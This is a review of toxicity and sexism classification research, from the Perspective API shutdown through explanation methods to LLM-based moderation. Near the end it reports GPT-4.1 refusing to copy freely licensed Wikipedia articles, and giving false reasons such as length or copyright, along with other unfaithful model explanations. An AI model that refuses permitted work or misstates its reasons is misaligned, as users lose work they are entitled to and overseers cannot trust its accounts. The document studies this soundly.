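Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool like Perspective has fallen. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and is not helping users move to another service.

Researchers will lose a standard instrument. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They set aside 18 critiques and sorted the rest by purpose:

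| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| To measure the toxicity of a language model's output | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| To filter text for training language models | 29 |

Some critics argue that researchers should never have relied so heavily on a model they could neither inspect nor control. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing a full record of changes or letting users choose a fixed version. In 2023, other researchers used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 changed in the other direction, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark. A new model could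 therefore have seemed safer than an older one just because researchers had scored it later.

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since people keep inventing slurs and coded insults, but it could have kept the old versions available so that researchers could repeat earlier measurements. After Perspective closes, they won't be able to repeat any. For example, Kirk and colleagues used Perspective scores to help select 70% of the EDOS posts, and nobody will be able to apply the same procedure to newer posts.

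Hartmann and colleagues also criticise some developers for using Perspective both to filter a language model's training text and to grade the model's output. If the filter removes harmless posts in African American English, the model is trained on less of the dialect. Grading the output with Perspective can't reveal this loss, because Perspective penalises the same dialect. The paper supports this argument with examples and earlier studies but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

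Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases but not fully explain them, because Jigsaw didn't document who the raters were or how they labelled the data. In one test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. The cause might be the raters, their instructions or the choice of training text, and each would need a different remedy. Jigsaw did publish more than its competitors, including some of its own bias tests. According to the paper, this openness is one reason Perspective's failures are so well known, and Perspective may not have been worse than tools nobody can inspect.

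The paper sets out ten requirements for a replacement. Among other things, the replacement should have fixed versions, state exactly what it measures, take the surrounding conversation into account and report its accuracy separately for each language. Its score should reflect how much people agree about a post, much as EXIST's soft labels do. Several organisations should fund it so that no single one can shut it down. Using context would mean collecting more personal data about the people who post and those they write about, a problem the paper does not fully solve.

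No existing classifier meets even the first two requirements together. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the name, as Jigsaw did. Anyone can download and keep Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but each user can write a different policy into the instructions, so two studies that use the same model may measure different things.

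Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored other text. Hartmann and colleagues also ask Jigsaw to release the model versions and rating guidelines.

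## Showing which words drove the decision

Hartmann and colleagues found that words such as "lucky" and "protect" led Perspective to miss some hate. They didn't need to see inside Perspective, because anyone who can submit text to a classifier can change a few words and see how the score changes. Popular feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP use such changes to calculate a number for each word, and an interface can then shade the words that contributed most.

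### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one post at a time:

1. Make many copies of the post and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy keeps more of the original post.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the score from the words that remain.

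The simple model is a sum. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if a copy still contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses a starting value *b* and a number *w*ᵢ for each word so as to minimise

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − (*b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ)]²

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for a copy, π(*z*) is the copy's weight, and the sum runs over all the copies. The numbers *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the explanation. A large positive one means that the word pushed the score towards "sexist".

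Suppose, with invented scores, that a post contains the words "women" and "dumb" and that nothing else in it matters. If each deleted word halves a copy's weight, LIME fits the scores as follows:

| Words left in the post | Classifier's score | LIME's simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| "women" only | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| "dumb" only | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The fitted numbers are 0.40 for "women" and 0.50 for "dumb". The fit isn't exact, and even predicts a negative probability for the empty copy, because the two words together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. If all four copies had equal weight, the numbers would be 0.35 and 0.45. The explanation therefore depends partly on how the copies are weighted, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

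A 20-word post has more than a million possible copies with words deleted. LIME uses a random sample of them, so two runs on the same post can produce somewhat different explanations. Deleting words can also leave odd text, such as "are delicate flowers who need to be cherished", the flower sentence without its first word. This probably resembles little that the classifier saw in training. *LIME-LLM* (2026) proposes probing models with fluent rewordings instead of broken text.

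### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are words and the winnings are the rise in the score. Start with neither word, add them one at a time, and note how much the score rises at each step. The result depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. Two words have only two:

| Order | "women" adds | "dumb" adds |
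|---|---|---|
| "women" first | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| "dumb" first | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Shapley values always add up in this way, but LIME's numbers don't have to. Here they are 0.40 and 0.50, which sum to 0.90 rather than 0.80.

For word *i* in a post of *n* words, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

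where *S* runs over every set of words that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of words in the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. For "women", *S* is either empty or contains "dumb", and each fraction is ½, so the value is ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35. Twenty words can come in about 2.4 quintillion orders. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, therefore usually estimates the values.

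These two numbers don't show how the words interact. On its own, "women" raises the score by 0.20 and "dumb" raises it by 0.30, but together they raise it by 0.80. The extra 0.30, more than a third of the total rise, appears only when both words are present, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them. A moderator would probably most want to know about this interaction, since the insult lies in calling women dumb.

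A second classifier could also score 0.10 with neither word and 0.90 with both, but 0.45 for "women" alone and 0.55 for "dumb" alone. In this classifier the words have no combined effect, yet their Shapley values are also 0.35 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.50, the second classifier would flag someone for calling a film dumb and the first would not, even though the shaded words would look the same for both.

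A third method, Integrated Gradients, needs access to the network's internal calculations, so outsiders couldn't use it on Perspective. It starts from a blank input, gradually fades in all the words together, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each word along the way. It can hide the same interaction between words. If the score follows 0.10 + 0.20*w* + 0.30*d* + 0.30*wd*, where *w* and *d* rise from 0 to 1 as "women" and "dumb" fade in, the method again gives 0.35 and 0.45.

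### Attribution on EDOS classifiers

In 2025, Rayhana, Shajalal and colleagues trained a range of models on EDOS posts and published LIME explanations for two of the posts in *Interpretable Sexism Detection with Explainable Transformers*. Their best model, based on GPT-2, had an F1 of 0.85 on their own split of the data. But the explanations came from a BiLSTM, an older type of network that isn't a transformer and scored 0.74.

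In a post that the BiLSTM correctly labelled not sexist, "computer" counted most against the sexist label and "women" counted most towards it. In the other post, a slur drove the sexist label. The paper concludes that people who see these explanations will understand the decisions, but it didn't test this with any readers. The first example would show them that the model treats the word "women" as a sign of sexism, as the RoBERTa model in the earlier LIME experiment did.

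Rayhana and colleagues also write that no EDOS team gave a human-understandable explanation of its model's decisions, but at least one team had tried. *DCU at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Verma, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that came 16th on the binary task with a macro-F1 of 0.856. The team ran Integrated Gradients on one of the system's models for ten test posts that the system had misclassified. They also asked two gender studies scholars and a researcher on online harm to label the posts and select the words that decided each label.

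When the scholars relabelled the five posts that EDOS counted as not sexist, they disagreed with the official label on four. All three EDOS annotators had also called one of those four sexist, even though its official label was "not sexist". Some of the system's apparent mistakes were therefore probably mistakes in the data. Highlighted words can show what influenced a model, but a person still has to judge whether the post is sexist.

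### Counting words from a Shapley list

Another EDOS team, Nakwijit, Samir and Purver (2023), used Shapley values to build a classifier in *Lexicools at SemEval-2023 Task 10*. They first trained BERT to separate sexist posts from others. They then calculated each word's average Shapley value across the training posts and put the highest-scoring words on a list for each type of sexism. To classify a new post, their program adds up the scores of the listed words in the post and chooses the type with the highest total.

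These are macro-F1 scores, averaged over five of the team's own splits of the data:

| Method | Four categories | Eleven subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley word list | 0.271 | 0.120 |
| Expanded Shapley word list | 0.449 | 0.316 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.397 | 0.250 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.568 | 0.272 |

The list beat BERT on the eleven subtypes, but only after the team had expanded it using BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets. They blanked out listed words in the training posts, had BERTweet fill the gaps, and gave each new word the category of the word it replaced. This expanded the derogation list from 587 words to 5,439, so much of the improvement is due to BERTweet.

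The original list probably did badly because its values came from a model trained only to tell sexist posts from others. A gendered slur is strong evidence of sexism but does little to show which of eleven subtypes a post belongs to. BERT was also a weak model to compare against, since the best EDOS team scored about twice as high on the official test set.

Nakwijit and colleagues suggest that BERT, with so few examples of each subtype, relied on much the same surface clues as the word list. Similar scores alone don't prove this, since equally accurate methods can make different mistakes. A separate test of their binary model gives more direct support. When they added or removed negation in more than 100 training posts, the model's label rarely changed, and the Shapley values in their example barely changed.

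Unlike every other system here, the word list always gives a faithful explanation, because the listed words and their scores are the whole calculation. The reasons it gives can still be bad. The original list for animosity included "bubblegum" and "oil", and the researchers warn that some entries merely reflect what happened to be common in the training data. A user whose post was removed because of such a word could at least see which word to dispute.

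### Testing highlights by deleting them

For a neural network, researchers usually test faithfulness by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how far the score falls. *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to BERT models trained on English and Italian tweets. The English model wrongly labelled "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Deleting "woman" lowered the predicted probability of misogyny by 0.48, while deleting any other word changed it by about 0.01 or less.

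SHAP passed this test, giving "woman" a value of 0.78 on a scale where the absolute values of all the words sum to 1. Integrated Gradients gave it −0.20, which would mean that the word pushed the model away from the misogynous label. The researchers recommend SHAP and another method based on removing words. They advise against using BERT's attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others, because the weights varied so much between parts of the network. They based these conclusions on a small number of examples and judged plausibility by their own expectations.

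The deletion test assumes that each word acts independently. The same model gave "Ann is in the kitchen" a misogyny probability of 0.53. Deleting "Ann" lowered it by 0.40 and deleting "kitchen" lowered it by 0.24. These drops add up to 0.64, which is more than the original probability, so the two effects can't be independent. Replacing "Ann" with "David" reduced the probability to 0.14, which suggests that the model had learned to associate women and kitchens with misogyny.

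Deletion can also make an important word look irrelevant. Suppose a post contains two slurs, and its score is 0.10 with neither slur and 0.90 with one or both. Deleting either slur alone leaves the score unchanged, so each looks unimportant, yet each has a Shapley value of 0.40. Something like this may have happened with an abusive tweet in which SHAP gave 0.24 to the first word of a sexual insult, although deleting the word hardly changed the score. Attanasio and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful, but the rest of the abuse may have been enough to keep the score high.

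For a developer, a highlighted word is most useful as a lead to check on more data. The researchers noticed that one vulgar word had driven a false alarm, so they checked every test tweet containing it. The model wrongly flagged 93% of the non-misogynous tweets with that word, compared with 49% of all non-misogynous tweets in the test set. This comparison is much stronger evidence of a fault than the single explanation that prompted it.

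### Training on the words people mark

To measure plausibility on a larger scale, researchers need to know which words people would choose. In 2021, Mathew and colleagues released HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Several annotators labelled each post and marked their rationales, the words that justified the label.

One measure of plausibility is token F1, which scores the overlap between the words a method highlights and the words annotators marked. If annotators marked the six words in "delicate flowers" and "need to be cherished", and a method highlighted "women", "delicate" and "flowers", the two sets would share two words, and token F1 would be 2 × 2 / (3 + 6) = 0.44.

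Mathew and colleagues found that models that classified posts well did not necessarily score well on plausibility or faithfulness. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training rewards a model for the right label even if it relied on a shortcut.

Developers can change the reward. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) trains a model to minimise

label error + λ × (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

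where *r*ᵢ is 1 if people marked word *i* and 0 otherwise. The word's attribution, *s*ᵢ, is rescaled so that the values in each post run from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the marked words matter. Suppose people marked the last two words of "women are delicate flowers" and the model's attributions were 1, 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The average squared gap would be 0.53. Attributions of 0.2, 0, 0.9 and 1 would reduce it to 0.01.

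On HateXplain, this kind of training raised macro-F1 from 0.82 to at most 0.84. On posts that mentioned an identity group, a model trained this way had a lower false-positive rate than the ordinary model. That may matter more than the small gain in macro-F1, since it suggests the model relies less on the group's name. In *X-MuTeST*, Koppula, Chirra and colleagues extended the approach to Hindi and Telugu by collecting rationales in those languages, and reported better classification and explanations.

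Because the model was trained to match the words people marked, a closer match is weaker evidence that those words drove its decision than it would otherwise be. The deletion test partly checks this, and in *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* the two measures favoured different methods. Attention overlapped most with the annotators' words, with a token F1 of 0.60. Deleting the words that Integrated Gradients highlighted lowered the model's confidence the most, by up to 0.74.

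LIME's word rankings had almost no correlation with those from the other methods. Two moderators looking at the same post could therefore see quite different words shaded if their platforms used different methods.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

If an explanation helps people understand a model, they should be able to predict its output. Researchers call this simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tables, and only two clearly helped. LIME helped only with tables, and a method based on prototypes (representative examples) helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

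*User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English* (Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid, 2026) applied this kind of test to a classifier that detects misogyny in text mixing Hindi and English. Many people in India mix the two languages in one sentence and write the Hindi in Roman letters, with no standard spelling. The study used a simulatability test and what-if questions with ten participants to compare three explanation techniques. Participants also marked the words that justified their own predictions, gave feedback on several aspects of the explanations and answered an open question about them.

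Integrated Gradients gave the more consistent and plausible explanations. In 2022 the same method had pointed in the wrong direction on "You are a smart woman", although the language and the classifier were different. Ten people are too few to settle which technique is best. The 2020 experiments also found that a plausible explanation does not necessarily help people predict what the model will do.

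*An Under-Explored Application for Explainable Multimodal Misogyny Detection in code-mixed Hindi-English* (Yadav, Kaushik and Mc Daid, 2026) describes a web application, built by the same researchers, that labels posts and memes in mixed Hindi and English and explains the labels with LIME or SHAP. Six PhD students in AI tried three test cases each. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave the application 1.6 for how stimulating it was and 0.6 for dependability, its lowest score. The researchers suggest that slow responses partly explain the low dependability score.

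The students' doubts about dependability may have been justified. One person had labelled all 4,193 training texts. The better text model had a macro-F1 of 0.93 for detecting misogyny but only 0.27 for labelling its ten types. In one demonstration, the other text model labelled a post as derogatory, objectifying and threatening, and SHAP highlighted "Aunty" and "sagging" as the biggest contributors. These words help explain the first two labels but not the third.

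### Why highlighting fails for implicit sexism

Implicit sexism often gets no explanation, because a platform would normally explain only the posts its classifier flags. Developers can still examine missed posts in a test set. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) does this for toxicity in general, using a RoBERTa model trained on news comments. The model was 94% accurate but missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments. The missed comments tended to be indirect or rhetorical, and their words had weak, scattered attributions. In false alarms, a single strong word often dominated the attributions.

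This could help a developer understand why a model fails. It would be less useful to a moderator as a warning sign, because the attributions in correctly flagged comments could also be spread over many words. Dhara and Sheth infer the pattern from selected examples and don't measure how common it is.

Highlighting has a different problem when the classifier does catch an implicitly sexist post. Suppose it flags the flower sentence for the right reason, that it presents women as fragile. This meaning comes from the combination of "women" and "delicate flowers", and removing either would lose it. Shapley values would divide the combined effect among the words, so the user would see several lightly shaded words that are harmless on their own.

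A method could report the effects of word combinations separately, like the 0.30 for "women" and "dumb" together. But even this nine-word sentence has 36 pairs of words and 84 groups of three, and the relevant combination may be larger. A user would still have to work out what was wrong with the combination.

Counterspeech causes a similar problem, since a woman who quotes an insult to condemn it uses the same words as the man who wrote it. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests this with 163 pairs of nearly identical short texts in mixed Hindi and English. The two texts in each pair have opposite labels, and across the test the presence of a slur doesn't predict the label. A system gets credit for a pair only if it labels both texts correctly.

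When both texts in a pair contain the slur, a program that flags every slur is 50% accurate, but it never gets both texts right. The study found that systems ranked differently by accuracy than by the share of pairs they got entirely right, and that a list of slurs could not solve the problem of counterspeech. Shading the slur doesn't help a moderator tell the two texts apart either, because the word could be equally dark in both.

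Some sexist posts imply a sexist claim without stating it. The man who joked that his "smart" car wouldn't start with his wife in the driver's seat never wrote that women are bad drivers. In one of the memes in Yadav and colleagues' application, a family complains that they were modern enough not to take a dowry, and then the wife took half the property in the divorce. The meme implies that women marry for money. A method that can only select words from the post can't show a moderator either stereotype, and neither can a person asked to mark the rationale, because someone has to put the missing claim into words.

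## Language models that classify a post and explain it in prose

A language model can state a claim that a post only implies, which highlighting words in the post cannot do. Given the joke about the "smart" car, it can write that the joke relies on the stereotype that women are bad drivers. It can also apply a newly written rule without any labelled examples.

### A written policy instead of labelled posts

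The EDOS systems learned where to draw the line from 14,000 labelled posts. A platform that uses a general language model can instead write its policy in ordinary language and send it to the model with each post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the method as a formula. The model receives the prompt

*q* = instruction + policy + post

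and returns a label, its reasoning and *P*(violation | *q*), the probability that the post breaks the policy. The platform acts if this probability exceeds a threshold, as it would with any other classifier's score. One way to get the probability is to look at how the model writes. Before each word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, so developers can read off the probability of "violation" at the point where the label belongs.

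Suppose the policy bans "posts that demean women, including praise that presents them as weak". For the flower sentence, a model might return "violation", a probability of 0.85 and the reason "Comparing women to delicate flowers presents them as fragile." If the platform later decides to allow such compliments, it can delete the clause about praise from the policy. To make the same change to a trained classifier, it would have to relabel the affected posts and retrain the model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) argues that being able to edit the policy text lets platforms respond quickly to new risks and changing norms.

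OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two free models that read a developer's policy each time they classify something. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model was 46.3% accurate on an internal test covering several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. A platform with that many good labels may therefore lose some accuracy by using these models instead, but it can change its rules quickly.

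*Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording or layout can change a model's decision on the same post. Someone who rewrites a rule only to make it clearer could therefore change what the platform removes. Testing each new version on old posts, as Reddit's Rules Hub allows, would reveal such changes.

### Training on right and wrong labels

Developers can also fine-tune a language model on labelled posts. Riahi Samani, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Approach*, did this with two small open models on EDOS. The better one was LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. These are its macro-F1 scores on the test set, with the best 2023 scores for comparison:

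| | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.509 | 0.288 | 0.141 |
| After fine-tuning on labelled posts | 0.816 | 0.615 | 0.445 |
| After further training on "human feedback" | 0.860 | 0.683 | 0.472 |
| Best 2023 team at each level | 0.875 | 0.733 | 0.561 |

The abstract gives 0.868 for the binary task, but the results table and the text give 0.860. Both scores are below the best of 2023 but above that year's median. On the subtypes, a much simpler system in the same study scored 0.486, higher than the language model, by feeding RoBERTa's output to a standard classifier.

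The researchers treated the official EDOS label as the preferred answer and every other label as a rejected one. For a post labelled animosity, they trained the model to prefer "animosity" to "derogation", "threats" and "prejudiced discussion". Human feedback usually means that people compare two of a model's outputs and choose the better one, but nobody made such comparisons here.

The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a copy saved before this stage. Let *r* be the probability that the model gives the right label and *w* the probability that it gives the wrong one, with *r*₀ and *w*₀ for the saved copy. For each pair of labels, training reduces

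loss = −ln σ(β [ln(*r*/*r*₀) − ln(*w*/*w*₀)])

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. Suppose β is 1 and the copy gives an animosity post a probability of 0.40 for animosity and 0.50 for derogation. The loss starts at 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, it falls to 0.34.

This teaches the model to separate labels it tends to confuse, which fits the gain of nearly seven points on the four categories. But the two answers in a pair differ only in their label, so the training can't reward a clear or accurate explanation. Riahi Samani and colleagues say that human feedback made the system more explainable, but nobody rated its explanations.

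In a separate step, another model converts the language model's text into numbers, and a logistic regression uses them to assign the system's final label. The label therefore depends on the text, but it could differ from the one the text supports.

### Sending uncertain posts to a debate

Alajmi and Pergola use their largest models only for difficult posts. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, first estimates the probability of each label. On the binary task, its prediction is final if the higher probability reaches a threshold. With more than two labels, a post goes to the larger models only if the highest probability is below one threshold and its lead over the next highest is below another. With hypothetical thresholds of 0.60 and 0.20, a post scoring 0.45 for derogation and 0.40 for animosity would go to the larger models. A post scoring 0.55 for derogation and 0.20 for animosity would not,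 because the lead of 0.35 is above the second threshold.

A model with 70 billion parameters then plays six characters: a layperson, a linguist, a psychologist, a legal expert, a gender studies expert and a woman who has experienced sexism. Each character gives a label, a reason and a confidence score. Next, the model writes a discussion in which the characters respond to each other and can change their minds, followed by a summary. Another large model acts as judge and gives the final label with a justification. The process takes nine model calls per post.

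In one example, five characters called a tweet sexist, but the legal expert found no discriminatory intent in the legal sense. In another, the small model wrongly labelled a post sexist, and the panel corrected it because the remark was about someone's appearance, not gender.

| | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.899 | 0.628 | 0.419 |
| With debate for uncertain posts | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.590 |

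The abstract reports a relative gain of 4.48% on the binary task over the earlier best score of 0.882, or about four percentage points. The debate added 2.3 of those points, and better training of the small model added the rest.

On the subtypes, about 83% of the debate's gain comes from two rare classes that together have 32 of the 970 posts. F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.97 for backhanded compliments and from 0.10 to 0.93 for condescending explanations. These scores imply that the system found all 18 compliments with one false alarm and all 14 condescending posts with two. That is surprisingly good, since the three human annotators had each given a different answer for 15 of the 18 compliments. The EDOS labels have been public since 2023, so the models might have seen them in training. But both large models scored below 0.29 on the subtypes when given a one-line instruction, which makes simple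 memorisation less likely. Testing the system on new posts would help show whether the models had memorised the labels.

The debate made some results worse. For posts that support the mistreatment of individual women, F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.19. Alajmi and Pergola suggest that the small model had learned from labelled posts the fine distinction in EDOS between blaming a victim and neutrally describing a risk. For animosity, the category with much of the implicit sexism, F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.52, but it rose to 0.66 when a different model, Qwen, played the characters.

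The expert roles themselves seem to have added little. In a separate test on EXIST tweets, expanding each character's background changed its ICM score by between −0.01 and +0.04, while adding a definition of sexism raised it by 0.10 to 0.14. The definition included posts that describe or criticise sexism, which EXIST also counts but a model would be unlikely to infer. Roles can still affect decisions. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that assigning personality types to small models changed which posts they classified as hateful.

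Routing prevents the debate from correcting mistakes that the small model makes with high confidence, and EDOS models often make such mistakes. It also leaves posts that the small model decides alone without a written reason.

### Newer models without special training

Alajmi and Pergola also tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in late 2025. It scored 0.731, 0.454 and 0.338 on the three EDOS levels, better than the other untrained models in the study but far below the trained systems. This was a weak test of policy-prompted moderation, because the binary prompt was only "Classify the following text as sexist or not sexist." It left out EDOS's rules, such as the exclusion of insults aimed at men.

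Models from 2026 have done well on HateCheck and on the Arabic comments used by Bazaid and Zubiaga. Neither test uses the EDOS labels, so it is unclear whether a 2026 model given the full EDOS guidelines would match a system trained on thousands of examples.

### How model-written explanations compare with human ones

*Beyond Binary Classification* asked people to rate explanations directly. The study used 828 short Spanish videos from TikTok, BitChute and YouTube. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, received the transcript and still images from each video and returned a label and a justification. It correctly identified whether a video was sexist for 86% of the TikTok and BitChute videos and 84% of the YouTube videos.

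For 100 of the videos, including all 51 that the annotators had marked as ironic or humorous, three experts wrote explanations of 35 to 50 words. They then rated human and model explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own. These are the averages of the three experts' mean ratings:

| Question | Human explanations | Claude's explanations |
|---|---|---|
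| Does it address the video and its label? | 4.34 | 4.42 |
| Does it add useful information? | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Does the video support its claims? | 4.30 | 4.22 |

The researchers compared the ratings separately for each expert and question, which made nine tests. The only statistically significant difference was that one expert rated the human explanations as more relevant. Even if there were no real differences, nine independent tests would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time. With about 35 videos per expert, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

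One video ironically lists the "privileges" of men, such as doing riskier jobs and retiring later. An expert's explanation mostly repeated the video's arguments and received ratings of 3, 3 and 2. Claude wrote that the irony played down the inequalities women face and reinforced stereotypes about work and family, and its explanation received 5, 5 and 4.

An explanation can be accurate and score well on these questions but still leave something out. In one video, the speaker tells men to be cold and calculating while the images sexualise women. Claude identified the stereotype in the speech but missed the objectification in the images.

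The experts also saw the correct labels when they rated the explanations. The study therefore measures how well an explanation supports a label the reader already has, not whether it would help a moderator notice a wrong label.

### Different models make different decisions

A platform's choice of model can matter as much as its written rules. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran more than 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups through seven systems. They used four general language models, two moderation services based on such models, and Perspective. These are the average scores that six of the systems gave to the same hateful sentences about two of the groups:

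| System | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The scores aren't on a common scale. Mistral's service flags text above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so a score of 0.50 leads to opposite decisions. But different scales can't explain why OpenAI's service scored sentences about Christians almost twice as high as the same sentences about "woke people", while Mistral's gave both versions about the same score.

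The systems also disagreed about friendly sentences that contain a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was against Black people, Claude scored these sentences from 0.86 to almost 1, and OpenAI's service scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. Neither result is obviously wrong, since one platform might ban slurs everywhere and another might allow friendly or reclaimed uses.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see what each model treats as hateful by default. A written policy could settle whether a slur in a friendly sentence counts as hateful. It would probably not remove every difference between models, since Wang and Song found that adding a definition made some models only slightly less likely to miss hate against women. Fasching and Lelkes's 2025 study tested models from 2024, using template sentences that are simpler than real posts.

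Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to text and found that some models changed their decision about whether it was hateful. How often decisions changed depended on the ethnicity, and larger models changed theirs less often.

### Changes without notice

A platform that rents a model from another company may find that the model's behaviour changes while its moderation policy stays the same. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, looked for such changes in the summer of 2025. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues and recorded how often each model refused. They added GPT-5 after its release in August, and also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation service.

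Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rose to 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI had announced no change in policy on either subject.

Language models can respond differently to identical requests, so the researchers ran some of the prompts 100 times with GPT-4.1. It always refused to repeat "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that article in earlier rounds. The researchers concluded that the increase for abortion was probably real.

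Refusing to repeat an article is a different task from flagging a user's post. OpenAI's moderation service, which is closer to what a platform would use, changed only when OpenAI publicly updated it. But a platform that uses a general model for moderation could face the same instability. If the model flagged a post 75% of the time, two users who posted the same words would get different results 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25).

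Human moderators are also inconsistent, and a fixed model would treat identical posts more alike than a changing group of moderators would. A platform can keep a model fixed by downloading an open one, staying on the same version and using settings that remove randomness. But a fixed model will also keep repeating its biases.

### Whether the reason shows how the model decided

The order in which a model writes its answer limits what its justification can show about how it chose the label. In the video study, the prompt asked for the label and the types of sexism before the justification. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the justification can't have influenced the label. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that most explanations in hate speech detection either come after the decision, as here, or only point to words. Reasoning written before a label can influence it, but the model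 might have given the same label after quite different reasoning.

Dai and colleagues found that some of the reasons models gave for refusing to repeat Wikipedia articles did not fit the models' behaviour. GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. When the researchers cut refused articles to the median length, GPT-4.1 still refused some of them as too long. In other cases it cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the text with attribution.

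*LPG* (2026) tested more directly whether decisions depend on the policy. For each unsafe example, it removed only the rule that the example broke, so a model applying the policy should have changed its answer to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to enforce written policies, did so in only 36%. If a model still calls a post a violation without the rule, the rule wasn't essential to its decision, even if its explanation cites it.

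A model's stated reasons can also change while its decision stays the same, as in Chance and Chang's study of reclaimed slurs. Or they can conflict with the decision, as MiniMax's sometimes did in Wang and Song's test. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard lists "hallucinated chains of thought" among the models' safety problems.

This evidence doesn't show that most written reasons are unfaithful. Writing out the reasoning made Qwen3-4B depend more on the relevant rule, which suggests that written reasoning can improve how a model applies a policy. But developers can't tell from the text alone whether a particular reason is faithful. To learn more, they can remove the rule or change one detail of the post, then check whether the label changes.

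### Checking a reason against the policy

An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful to how the model reached its decision. When a user appeals, the reviewer needs to know whether the post breaks a rule, and a clear explanation makes that easier to check. Platforms already accept this from human moderators, who may remove a post because it annoyed them and then cite a rule that it did break.

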